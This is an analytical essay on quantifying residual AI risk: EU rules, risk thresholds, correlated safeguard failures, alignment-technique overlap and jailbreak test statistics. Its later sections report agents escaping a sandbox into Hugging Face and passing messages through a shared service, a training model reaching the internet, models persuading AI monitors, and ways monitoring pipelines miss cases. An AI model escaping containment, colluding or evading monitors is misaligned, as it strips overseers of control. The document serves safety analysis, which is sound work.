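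The EU AI Act article doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting it through precaution, proportionality and the British standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", which would let providers take cost into account. A stricter reading would leave providers unsure whether any residual risk to someone's rights could be acceptable.

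Margins appear in the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic" risk, set criteria for accepting it, and apply those criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for three kinds of trouble:

- The danger itself may change, for example if a model becomes more capable after the assessment.
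- The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers failed to bring out everything the model could do.
- The safeguards may fail because people get round them, turn them off or subvert them.

A company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with the margin included. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess the risks again. Before release it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, describes the margins and sets out the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. That last requirement resembles the search for failures in robust decision making. The Code also mentions the precautionary principle, especially for risks where scientific data don't yet allow a full assessment.

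The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, which need only be "appropriate". It also accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". A company can compare 0.24 with 0.1, but it's hard to say what a margin on "moderate" would be, other than treating the risk as one grade worse. The company makes the first judgement about its own model, and outsiders can check that judgement only as far as the report allows.

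Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls began in August 2026. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often applied their thresholds without any margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" without a measurable meaning. A margin has to be measured from a clear limit, so most of these companies would need to define one before they could add a margin.

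### Numerical limits on risk

A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Most AI developers use capability thresholds instead. The Code likewise requires signatories to define risk levels mainly by capability, though they may add risk estimates.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in numerical limits. A regulator can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas two capability thresholds may allow very different amounts of harm without anyone noticing. A company that sets the limit in advance can't decide that a result is fine after seeing it. The company can also choose the cheapest way to meet the limit, so the rule doesn't tie developers to safeguards that may soon be out of date.

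Other industries use such limits, but they don't agree on them. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. AI regulators who wanted to adopt an existing limit for such an accident would find values that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

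Regulators also have to define what the limit covers. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI regulator allowed 0.1 harmful events a year for each of nine kinds of attack and set no overall limit, a developer could comply while adding up to 0.9 events a year.

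The most serious objection is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, for reasons already seen in the cyber and biology models. A limit of one in a million gives little protection if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100. Such a limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which is easy to do when so many of the inputs are matters of judgement. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having different people estimate each step so that nobody can steer the total.

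They conclude that developers should use risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and that the numbers should inform decisions but not determine them. They would give the numbers more weight as estimates improve. They think regulators have more right than companies to choose the limit, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. This seems sensible, but a number that only informs a decision is easy to ignore when it's inconvenient. A company that goes ahead despite exceeding its own limit ought at least to say so publicly and explain why.

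### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians hold that a rational person should assign a single probability to each possibility, however shaky, and choose the option with the lowest expected loss. They accept that people are uncertain about probabilities. If half the trusted experts say 10% and half say 90%, a Bayesian who trusts them equally uses 50% and picks the partial safeguard. Someone who refuses to name a probability still has to act, and it would be better to know what that choice assumes. In the table, expected loss justifies choosing the halt over the partial safeguard only for someone who thinks the severe scenario is at least 80% likely.

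They also argue that people without a single probability can incur a sure loss through choices they consider permissible. Take a developer whose range is 10% to 90% and who considers any swap permissible unless the new option is worse at every probability in the range. Its preferences are incomplete, because it neither prefers the halt to releasing without a safeguard nor the reverse. It starts with the halt, at a loss of $50 billion, and may swap this for a release with no safeguard. It may then swap back to a halt that now costs $51 billion, because at 90% the release has an expected loss of $90 billion. Both swaps were permissible, but the developer is back at a halt and $1 billion worse off. A company would incur the same kind of loss, without anyone tricking it, if it stopped a project, restarted it after a change of management and then stopped it again.

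Maxmin has a similar problem. Suppose the probability that the scenario is severe is between 20% and 80%. One bet pays 10 if it's severe, another pays 10 if it's mild, and each costs 4. If the developer considers each bet alone, the worst expected payoff is 2, which is less than the cost, so the developer refuses both. Buying both would have guaranteed a payoff of 10 for a cost of 8.

The usual answer is that people can consider the whole plan. A developer that remembers giving up a halt at 50 can refuse to accept one at 51, and one that sees both bets can take them as a package. With some discipline, a developer can do this without settling on a single probability. But it helps only with choices the developer can see together, and safety decisions are often made years apart by different people.

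A stronger version of the reply applies to minimax regret. Suppose the partial safeguard removes only 15% of the severe harm, so that its loss in the severe scenario is 95. Its greatest regret is 45, compared with 50 for either alternative, so the developer chooses it. Yet it does not have the lowest expected loss at any probability. Tossing a coin between releasing with no safeguard and halting would do better, with an average regret of 25 in both scenarios. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that randomising can minimise regret when nobody knows whether a treatment helps or harms. That is reasonable for a doctor with 1,000 patients, who can treat half of them and learn from the result, but a developer with one system would find it hard to explain to the public.

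The Bayesians are right that a hedge should make sense at some probability its supporters would defend, which is easy to check. The 15% safeguard fails this test. The original safeguard passes at any probability between 20% and 80%, so a developer can use it without settling on a number in that range. The two sides disagree in practice only when the range of plausible probabilities crosses 20% or 80%. The Bayesian must then decide which side of the boundary the probability falls on, using an estimate that may be little better than a guess, while the hedger must choose a decision rule.

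### When every option is dangerous

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If the precautionary principle means avoiding anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, releasing an AI system might help someone start an epidemic, but halting it might delay a vaccine that would have stopped one, and a partial safeguard might block the biologist developing that vaccine. He argues that people escape this paralysis by noticing some dangers and overlooking others, so the principle protects them from the dangers they already fear.

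This objection works against the crude version of the principle, but less well against rules that compare the options. The table could include a third scenario, in which the system is harmless and would have helped to end a pandemic. The losses in that scenario would be 0 with no safeguard, 20 with the partial safeguard and 120 with a halt. The worst losses across all three scenarios would then be 100, 60 and 120, so a developer who minimises the worst loss would choose the partial safeguard instead of a halt. The greatest regrets, at 50, 20 and 120, also favour the partial safeguard. Neither rule forbids every option, and both account for the danger of too much caution if someone has included it among the scenarios.

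The result does depend on which scenarios are on the list. Adding one reversed the advice of the worst-loss rule, and adding another could reverse it again. The developer needs some standard for which scenarios are plausible enough to include, and any such standard is a rough judgement of probability. A developer who hedges doesn't have to say whether a scenario has a 5% or a 50% chance, but still has to judge some scenarios too unlikely to include.

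Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, under which people give special weight to avoiding the worst outcome while still counting the costs. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, has suggested that it is reasonable to consider only the worst case when three conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond the outcome they can guarantee, and the alternatives have possible outcomes they could not accept.

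In the original table, a developer who halts instead of using the partial safeguard gives up 40 in the mild scenario to save 10 in the severe one. Few people would call a loss of 60 unacceptable and a loss of 50 tolerable, so Gardiner's conditions don't hold and the halt looks excessive. The conditions plausibly would hold if the severe scenario were human extinction and the partial safeguard only halved its chance.

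## Do safeguards fail together?

Several safeguards protect people only if they don't all fail at once. In the invented example, the estimates of 0.6% of attempts getting through and 0.03 harmful events a year are based on the assumption that the three safeguards fail independently. But a developer who tests each safeguard separately learns only the three failure rates, which are consistent with almost any amount of overlap between the failures.

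Suppose all 100 attempts in a year met each safeguard on its own. Twenty would beat the refusal training, 10 would beat the filter and 30 would beat the monitoring. An attempt gets through only if it belongs to all three groups, so the number that get through can't exceed the smallest group, which is 10. It could also be zero, because the groups add up to only 60 and needn't overlap. The share that gets through is therefore somewhere from 0 to 10%. Since 5% of unblocked attempts succeed, the residual risk is somewhere from 0 to 0.5 events a year. For any three safeguards with failure probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the limits, which statisticians call Fréchet bounds, are

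*max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ chance that all three fail ≤ min(a, b, c)*

The lower limit is above zero only for very poor safeguards. If each of the three missed 90 attempts in 100, each would stop 10. Together they could stop at most 30, so at least 70 would get through.

How much the safeguards' failures overlap can matter more than the quality of any one safeguard. If the failures are independent, the estimate is 0.03 events a year. Halving the filter's failure probability lowers that to 0.015, while complete overlap raises it almost 17-fold, to the upper limit of 0.5. A fourth safeguard that missed 20% of attempts would cut the independent estimate to 0.006 but leave the upper limit at 0.5.

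Testing two safeguards together narrows the range. If 3% of attempts beat both the refusal training and the filter, no more than 3% can beat all three, and the upper limit falls to 0.15 events a year.

### Attempts that are hard for every safeguard

Safeguards can fail together even if nothing connects them, because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose skilled attackers make a tenth of the attempts in the example. Suppose also that the safeguards fail independently within each group, skilled and less skilled, and that the average failure rates are the same as before.

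| | Skilled attackers (10% of attempts) | Everyone else (90%) | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training fails | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Filter fails | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Monitoring fails | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| All three fail | 27% | 0.2% | 2.9% |

Nearly five times as many attempts get through as the simple multiplication predicts, and the residual risk is about 0.14 events a year. Skilled attackers make 94% of the attempts that get through.

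In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar pattern in software. Some engineers had hoped to make programs more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and using the answer that most versions gave. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran every version on the same million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

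The students had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem hard. Some made the same mistake, and others made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs. Three AI safeguards could easily be less independent than the students were, for instance if one company trained all of them on the same list of known attacks.

Layers still help even with this much overlap. In the table, 2.9% of attempts get through, far fewer than the 10% that would beat the filter alone. Reporting 0.6% would understate the share that gets through.

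### One cause that defeats everything

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recounts how the fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, leaving a single switch to prevent a detonation. The paper also quotes the American nuclear regulator's definition of defence in depth, which calls for layers that are independent as well as redundant. The bomb's mechanisms were redundant but not independent, because one crash could disable several of them.

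This is common-cause failure, and a small amount of it can dominate the total. Suppose 1% of attempts in the example use a trick that defeats all three safeguards, while the other 99% face them as before. The share that gets through is

*0.01 + 0.99 × 0.006 ≈ 0.016*

So about 1.6% of attempts get through, and the residual risk is about 0.08 events a year, nearly two thirds of it from the trick. Adding more safeguards that the trick also defeats has a limited effect. A fourth safeguard of this kind that missed only 10% of ordinary attempts would lower the risk to 0.053, and no number of them could get it below 0.05. A safeguard that missed half of all attempts, whether or not they used the trick, would lower it to 0.04.

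Safeguards may also fail together because of an event inside the company, as when one setting at Anthropic disabled both filters and logs. If all safeguards are down for three or four days a year, about 1% of attempts will also face none, provided attempts arrive evenly. But attempts may cluster during an outage, because an attacker who notices it can make many attempts and tell other people.

Nuclear engineers have had to estimate this sort of thing for decades. Suppose a reactor has two identical cooling pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 times. But a flood could reach both, or a technician could fit the same faulty part twice. The beta-factor method, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, assumes that a fraction *β* of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable both pumps. If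 *Q* is the chance that one pump fails, then

*chance that both fail = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²*

With *Q* at 0.01 and *β* at 0.1, the chance that both pumps fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 11 times what it would be if they failed independently. A third pump would lower the chance that all fail only to 0.001, compared with one in a million if failures were independent.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 also used a rougher method in places, taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for independent failures and for complete dependence. In the invented example, that is the square root of 0.006 × 0.1, so about 2.4% of attempts would get through and the residual risk would be 0.12 events a year. There is no particular reason to expect the true figure to be 2.4%, but it is probably a better guess than the 0.6% for independent failures.

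Analysts can estimate *β* for pumps from the failure records of many similar pumps. AI developers have no comparable record, and their safeguards are not identical copies, so the same trick might account for 10% of the filter's failures but only 3% of the monitoring's. Attackers also deliberately search for tricks that defeat several safeguards at once, whereas floods disable pumps by chance. If someone publishes a trick that defeats every safeguard, the 1% could become 20% within a week.

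### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for overlap among techniques meant to make AI systems behave as people intend. They first consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten techniques would fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than relying on one technique that fails 1% of the time.

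They compare seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **AI feedback:** another AI system does the rating, following principles that people wrote.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than the supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
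- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then uses the result to train a stronger one.

They also consider seven failure modes, which they define as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

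| Failure mode | Techniques exposed to it |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training generalises badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | All except debate and Scientist AI |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | All except representation engineering and iterated amplification |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
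| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification |
| Developers won't or can't pay the extra cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

(This follows the paper's discussion. Its summary table is kinder to iterated amplification, which it clears of faked behaviour and collusion, and it lists Scientist AI as unclear on extreme capability.)

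Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three cheapest techniques to add to current models, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. A developer who used all three would have much less protection than three independent layers would give. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses are expensive, and companies in a race may not use them. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects might. They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because bad generalisation is the only listed failure mode that clearly affects both. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice with the most capable models.

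Their general lesson for research is that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be more useful than a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as everything else. The cruder fourth safeguard in the example was better for this reason. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change, and being more cautious about building dangerous systems if the failures of the available techniques turn out to be highly correlated.

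The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Counting shared failure modes doesn't give a correlation, which also depends on how likely each mode is to occur and to defeat each technique. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model fakes good behaviour. If it does, two techniques each fail half the time, independently; otherwise they always work. Each technique then fails 5% of the time, and both fail 2.5% of the time, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent overall. If the chance of faking were 1%, both would fail only 0.25% of the time, but the table would look the same. The table also leaves out monitoring and sandboxes, so it doesn't show whether those would catch a model whose training had failed.

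### OpenAI's layers

Developers' case for layering safeguards depends mostly on combining different kinds of measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers: alignment training, sandboxes, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it, or alert people who can step in.

OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. While a model is still in training, nobody can be sure how it will behave, so the company depends more on sandboxes and monitoring and gives the most advanced models no live internet access. Alignment and system-level controls matter more later, when employees and customers need the model to reach more systems. At each stage, staff assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for that model and its access. This is the right approach, because testing each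 of the four layers separately would not show how much their failures overlap.

One safeguard can also shorten another's failure, an effect that multiplying their failure probabilities leaves out. If a monitor detects a broken sandbox, people can repair it, so the failure lasts minutes instead of months. This works only if the monitor is running and somebody acts on the alert.

Much of this was missing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Other protections were running but were weaker than the company had assumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main gaps.

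| Protection | State during the evaluations | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT | Absent | In a later test, they could cut models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| Automatic review of actions | Absent | It would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | Absent | The current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
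| Sandbox | Weaker than assumed | Agents combined unknown flaws in a service that supplied software packages |
| Separation between agents | Weaker than assumed | Agents left each other messages in the same service |

Multiplying the failure probabilities of all OpenAI's usual safeguards would have given a very low estimate of risk that didn't apply to these evaluations. This was largely a failure of coverage. The monitoring of written reasoning wasn't running, so the case isn't evidence that sandboxes and monitors fail together when both are running.

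The failures did have common causes, though. The decision to test the models' full abilities removed several protections at once, when the models had the most reason to attack computer systems. Such testing didn't require leaving out the monitoring, which can observe a model without limiting it. The package service was another common cause, because it gave agents a way to reach the internet and to communicate. Many workloads also used the same login credential for it, according to OpenAI's technical report.

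A later incident went better because monitoring caught what network isolation had failed to prevent, which is how layered safeguards are meant to work. In September, a model in training used a mistake in the network's settings to reach the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from IT之家, adds that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

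It is only one case, and known cases are a biased sample. If isolation and monitoring both fail, the company may not find out, so its records will tend to contain failures that a second layer caught. OpenAI's replay of the July incident is also a favorable test of its monitoring. Business Today reports that in the replay, the expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, but OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors. The monitors may do less well against a different kind of escape.

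### Making failures less likely to coincide

After July, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and redesigned its network controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says a single compromise should no longer be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. In fault-tree terms, the company is trying to remove the minimal cut sets that contain only one failure.

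It also built a central stop mechanism called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that it works at the point where models generate output, instead of relying on the code of each research job, which changes often. If the service goes down, it refuses all requests, so an outage stops the models instead of letting them keep running. This sensibly separates the stop mechanism from what it has to stop. But every research job now depends on one service, and refusing requests during an outage doesn't protect against a running service that wrongly approves them.

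The problem is harder when the monitors are themselves AI models, because an argument that persuades one model to break a rule may well persuade a similar model that no rule was broken. METR used AI models similar to those in the incident to analyse what the agents had done, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the analysis was often swayed by the agents' reasoning. It might help to use a different developer's model as the monitor, or to show one monitor only the agents' actions and not their reasoning. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that these measures are enough.

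Later stages of monitoring don't necessarily catch what earlier stages miss. OpenAI describes a system in which detectors that need little computing inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough investigators. This keeps the computing used for monitoring to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. But if the investigators see only what the detectors pass on, they can't correct the detectors' misses. If the detectors miss 10% of dangerous cases, the whole system misses at least 10%, however good the later stages are.

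One safeguard can damage another. If developers train a model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it may learn to hide the reasoning that monitors rely on. OpenAI's guidelines from September therefore recommend keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The guidelines also recommend attacking the sandbox, the infrastructure behind it, the outer perimeter and every service a model could touch during training. Testing the whole stack directly measures how much the safeguards' failures overlap. In the invented example, 1,000 realistic attempts against all three safeguards together would produce about 6 successes if the failures were independent, about 16 with the 1% trick, and up to 100 with complete overlap. Red teams could distinguish these cases fairly easily.

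A test could miss an outage that happens afterward, or a safeguard that staff leave out of one environment. OpenAI recommends continuous testing, since several harmless-looking changes can combine over a few weeks to open a gap. Developers also need to confirm that each safeguard is switched on wherever the estimate assumes it is.

### Putting dependence into the estimate

SaferAI's modellers treated the quantities in their cyber scenarios as independent, which they acknowledge is a limitation. If ransomware became more profitable, for example, more gangs would use it and their victims would spend more on defence, so the number of attacks and the chance of success would change together. The modellers could have represented such links with copulas, functions that combine separate probability distributions into a joint one. They decided not to because experts would also have had to estimate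 the strength of the links, and poor estimates might have done more harm than good.

That worry is reasonable, because ten quantities have 45 pairs and the experts in the cyber study already had about 50 estimates to make. Pairwise estimates are less necessary for the steps of an attack, because the estimate for each step already assumes success at the earlier ones. Similarly, Cappelen and colleagues' figure for each barrier assumes that the earlier barriers failed.

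Developers could treat safeguards in the same way. They would estimate how likely an attempt that has beaten the refusal training is to beat the filter, and how likely one that has beaten both is to escape the monitoring. Suppose these probabilities are 30% and 50%, compared with 10% and 30% for attempts in general. With 20% of attempts beating the refusal training, the share that gets past all three safeguards is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%, and the residual risk is 0.15 events a year.

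Unless somebody tests the safeguards together, these two answers are guesses, but leaving them out amounts to guessing 10% and 30%. With a limit of 0.1 events a year, the system passes if the estimate assumes independent failures (0.03), passes narrowly if it includes the 1% trick (0.08), and fails at 0.15. A developer who doesn't yet know which estimate is closest could at least publish all three, along with the upper bound of 0.5.

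## Can tests show in advance that a safeguard rarely fails?

Testing the safeguards together can show how much their failures overlap, but only if the failures are common enough to turn up in the test. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is *(1 − p)ⁿ*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). After 3,000 clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. That result is consistent with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5 million.

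In the invented example, people make 100 attempts a year, and 5% of unblocked attempts succeed. To keep harmful events to 0.1 a year, the safeguards can let through at most 2% of attempts, and 150 trials without a failure would be enough to show that they meet this limit. But a system that lets through 0.6%, as in the original estimate, has only a 41% chance of completing 150 trials without a failure. A developer would do better to run 500 trials and allow up to four failures. Passing that test would support the same 2% limit, and the 0.6% system would pass about 82% of the time.

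*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives July 2026 results from 1,500 attacks that the non-profit FAR.AI ran against each of four leading models. FAR.AI was looking for "universal jailbreaks", attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. It found 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 500 such attacks could still be a universal jailbreak for the last two models. Only 500 of the attacks had expert guidance, and those accounted for 385 of the 448 successes against Grok. For expert-guided attacks alone, the bound for Claude and GPT is about 1 in 170.

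FAR.AI puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for either of these models above $14,200. If the unsuccessful search cost $14,200, the rule of three supports a weaker claim, that the average cost is above about $4,700. This bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from a set of about 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI says that meeting its standard does not make a model secure.

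### Failure rates too low to test

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked whether anyone could show that an aircraft's flight software fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 340 years, and the simulated flights would have to match real ones very closely. Littlewood and Strigini also gave a rule of thumb: if someone starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and the software then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only about 50%.

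They concluded that other kinds of evidence, such as a careful development process, a good record for earlier products, and mathematical proof, could strengthen the case somewhat but could not make up for such a large shortage of testing. Changing the software also weakens the evidence, because the old tests were of a different program. AI developers replace their models every few months, and the new model is not always harder to attack. In an account of GPT-6.2 that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it adjusted what the models refuse after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

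Whether this matters for an AI safeguard depends on how severe the harm is. The 2% in the invented example is easy to test for. But suppose each harmful event would kill 1,000 people, and a regulator applied the Dutch nuclear limit of one such accident in a billion years. The safeguards could then let through at most 1 attempt in 5 billion, and showing that would take 15 billion trials without a failure.

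An assessor who has other evidence can take it into account using conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and others set out in 2011. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend all of those probabilities. In the conservative version, the assessor might state only that, before any testing, they are 90% sure the safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 trials. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses whichever leads to the least favourable conclusion.

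Suppose the aim is to show that the failure rate is no higher than *b*, and the assessor starts with confidence *θ* that it is no higher than some smaller rate *ε*. In the worst case, the safeguard fails at exactly *ε* if the assessor is right and just above *b* if the assessor is wrong. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *b* is at least

*θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]*

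The table shows how many clean trials it takes to reach 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is no higher than 0.01% | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Compared with the 3,000 trials the simple rule requires, good earlier evidence cuts the testing needed by almost three quarters, and bad earlier evidence nearly doubles it. For AI safeguards that face skilled attackers, the earlier evidence is mostly bad. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That record would make a starting confidence of 90% hard to defend.

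### From attempts to people

Published test results often give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists this figure for 54 models. The table gives its results for three models released in November 2026, on attempts to get help with chemical weapons. The last two columns show what would follow if every attempt were independent.

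| Model | One attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |

On biological weapons, all three did slightly worse, at 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2% per attempt.

If a rate of 1.4% applied to everyone, about half of the people who tried 50 times would get some help. How much harm that help leads to depends on how much of it they need and how long they persist. Repeated attempts also increase the amount of testing a developer has to do. If each of the 100 people in the invented example makes 50 independent attempts, keeping the share who get through below 2% requires a rate per attempt below 0.04%. Showing that takes about 7,400 trials without a failure, instead of 150.

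Bans lower the chance that someone eventually gets past the filter because they limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success and each failed attempt carries a 10% chance of losing the account. Someone who keeps trying until they succeed or are banned has a 12% chance of getting through, compared with 51% for someone who can make 50 attempts without risk of a ban. If the person who can be banned has three accounts, their chance rises to 33%. A developer therefore needs to know how easily people can open new accounts as well as how often its filter fails.

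Real attempts are not independent, either. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past the safeguards 157,308 times (2.8% of messages). They sent nearly 1,300 messages each on average. If everyone had sent about that many and success were a matter of luck, practically everyone would have succeeded. Only 1,179 people did, and they averaged 133 successes each. Skill probably explains much of the difference, though the figures don't prove it, because many of the others may have given up after a few messages.

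When attackers differ in skill, fewer of them get through than the average success rate suggests. Suppose 4% of attackers know a method that works 35% of the time, and nobody else ever succeeds. The average success rate is then 1.4% per attempt. If every attacker had that same chance, 51% would succeed at least once in 50 attempts, but here only 4% do. This makes the safeguards look much better, but more attackers could succeed if one of the 4% publishes the method.

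Attackers also learn as they go. If someone's chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every try, they have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. A tester who measured only first tries would predict 5%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that in Gray Swan's tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

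Some tests avoid the conversion by counting a series of attempts as one trial. iAfrica also reports Gray Swan's results for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. An attack succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of trials against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of trials against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the same type of attack succeeded within ten attempts roughly 50% of the time, so the best models have probably improved a lot, though the two sets of attacks differ.

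AISI measures how long its red team takes to get past a model's safeguards. The government announcement says that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that in 2026 the team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Because these times include what the attackers learned along the way, they are more informative than a rate per attempt about the risk from a determined expert, though not about the risk from a crowd of amateurs.

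### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

A test with no failures contains more information than the rule of three uses. Two prompts may both produce only refusals in testing, even though one would draw out a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. When the harmful answer is a specific text, they can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

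The next step is to measure how the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the sample of prompts grows. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million), and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in prompts. If it keeps halving at that rate, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. A developer could therefore test 1,000 prompts, almost certainly see no harmful answer, and still predict that 100,000 prompts will include one that produces a harmful answer about a tenth of the time.

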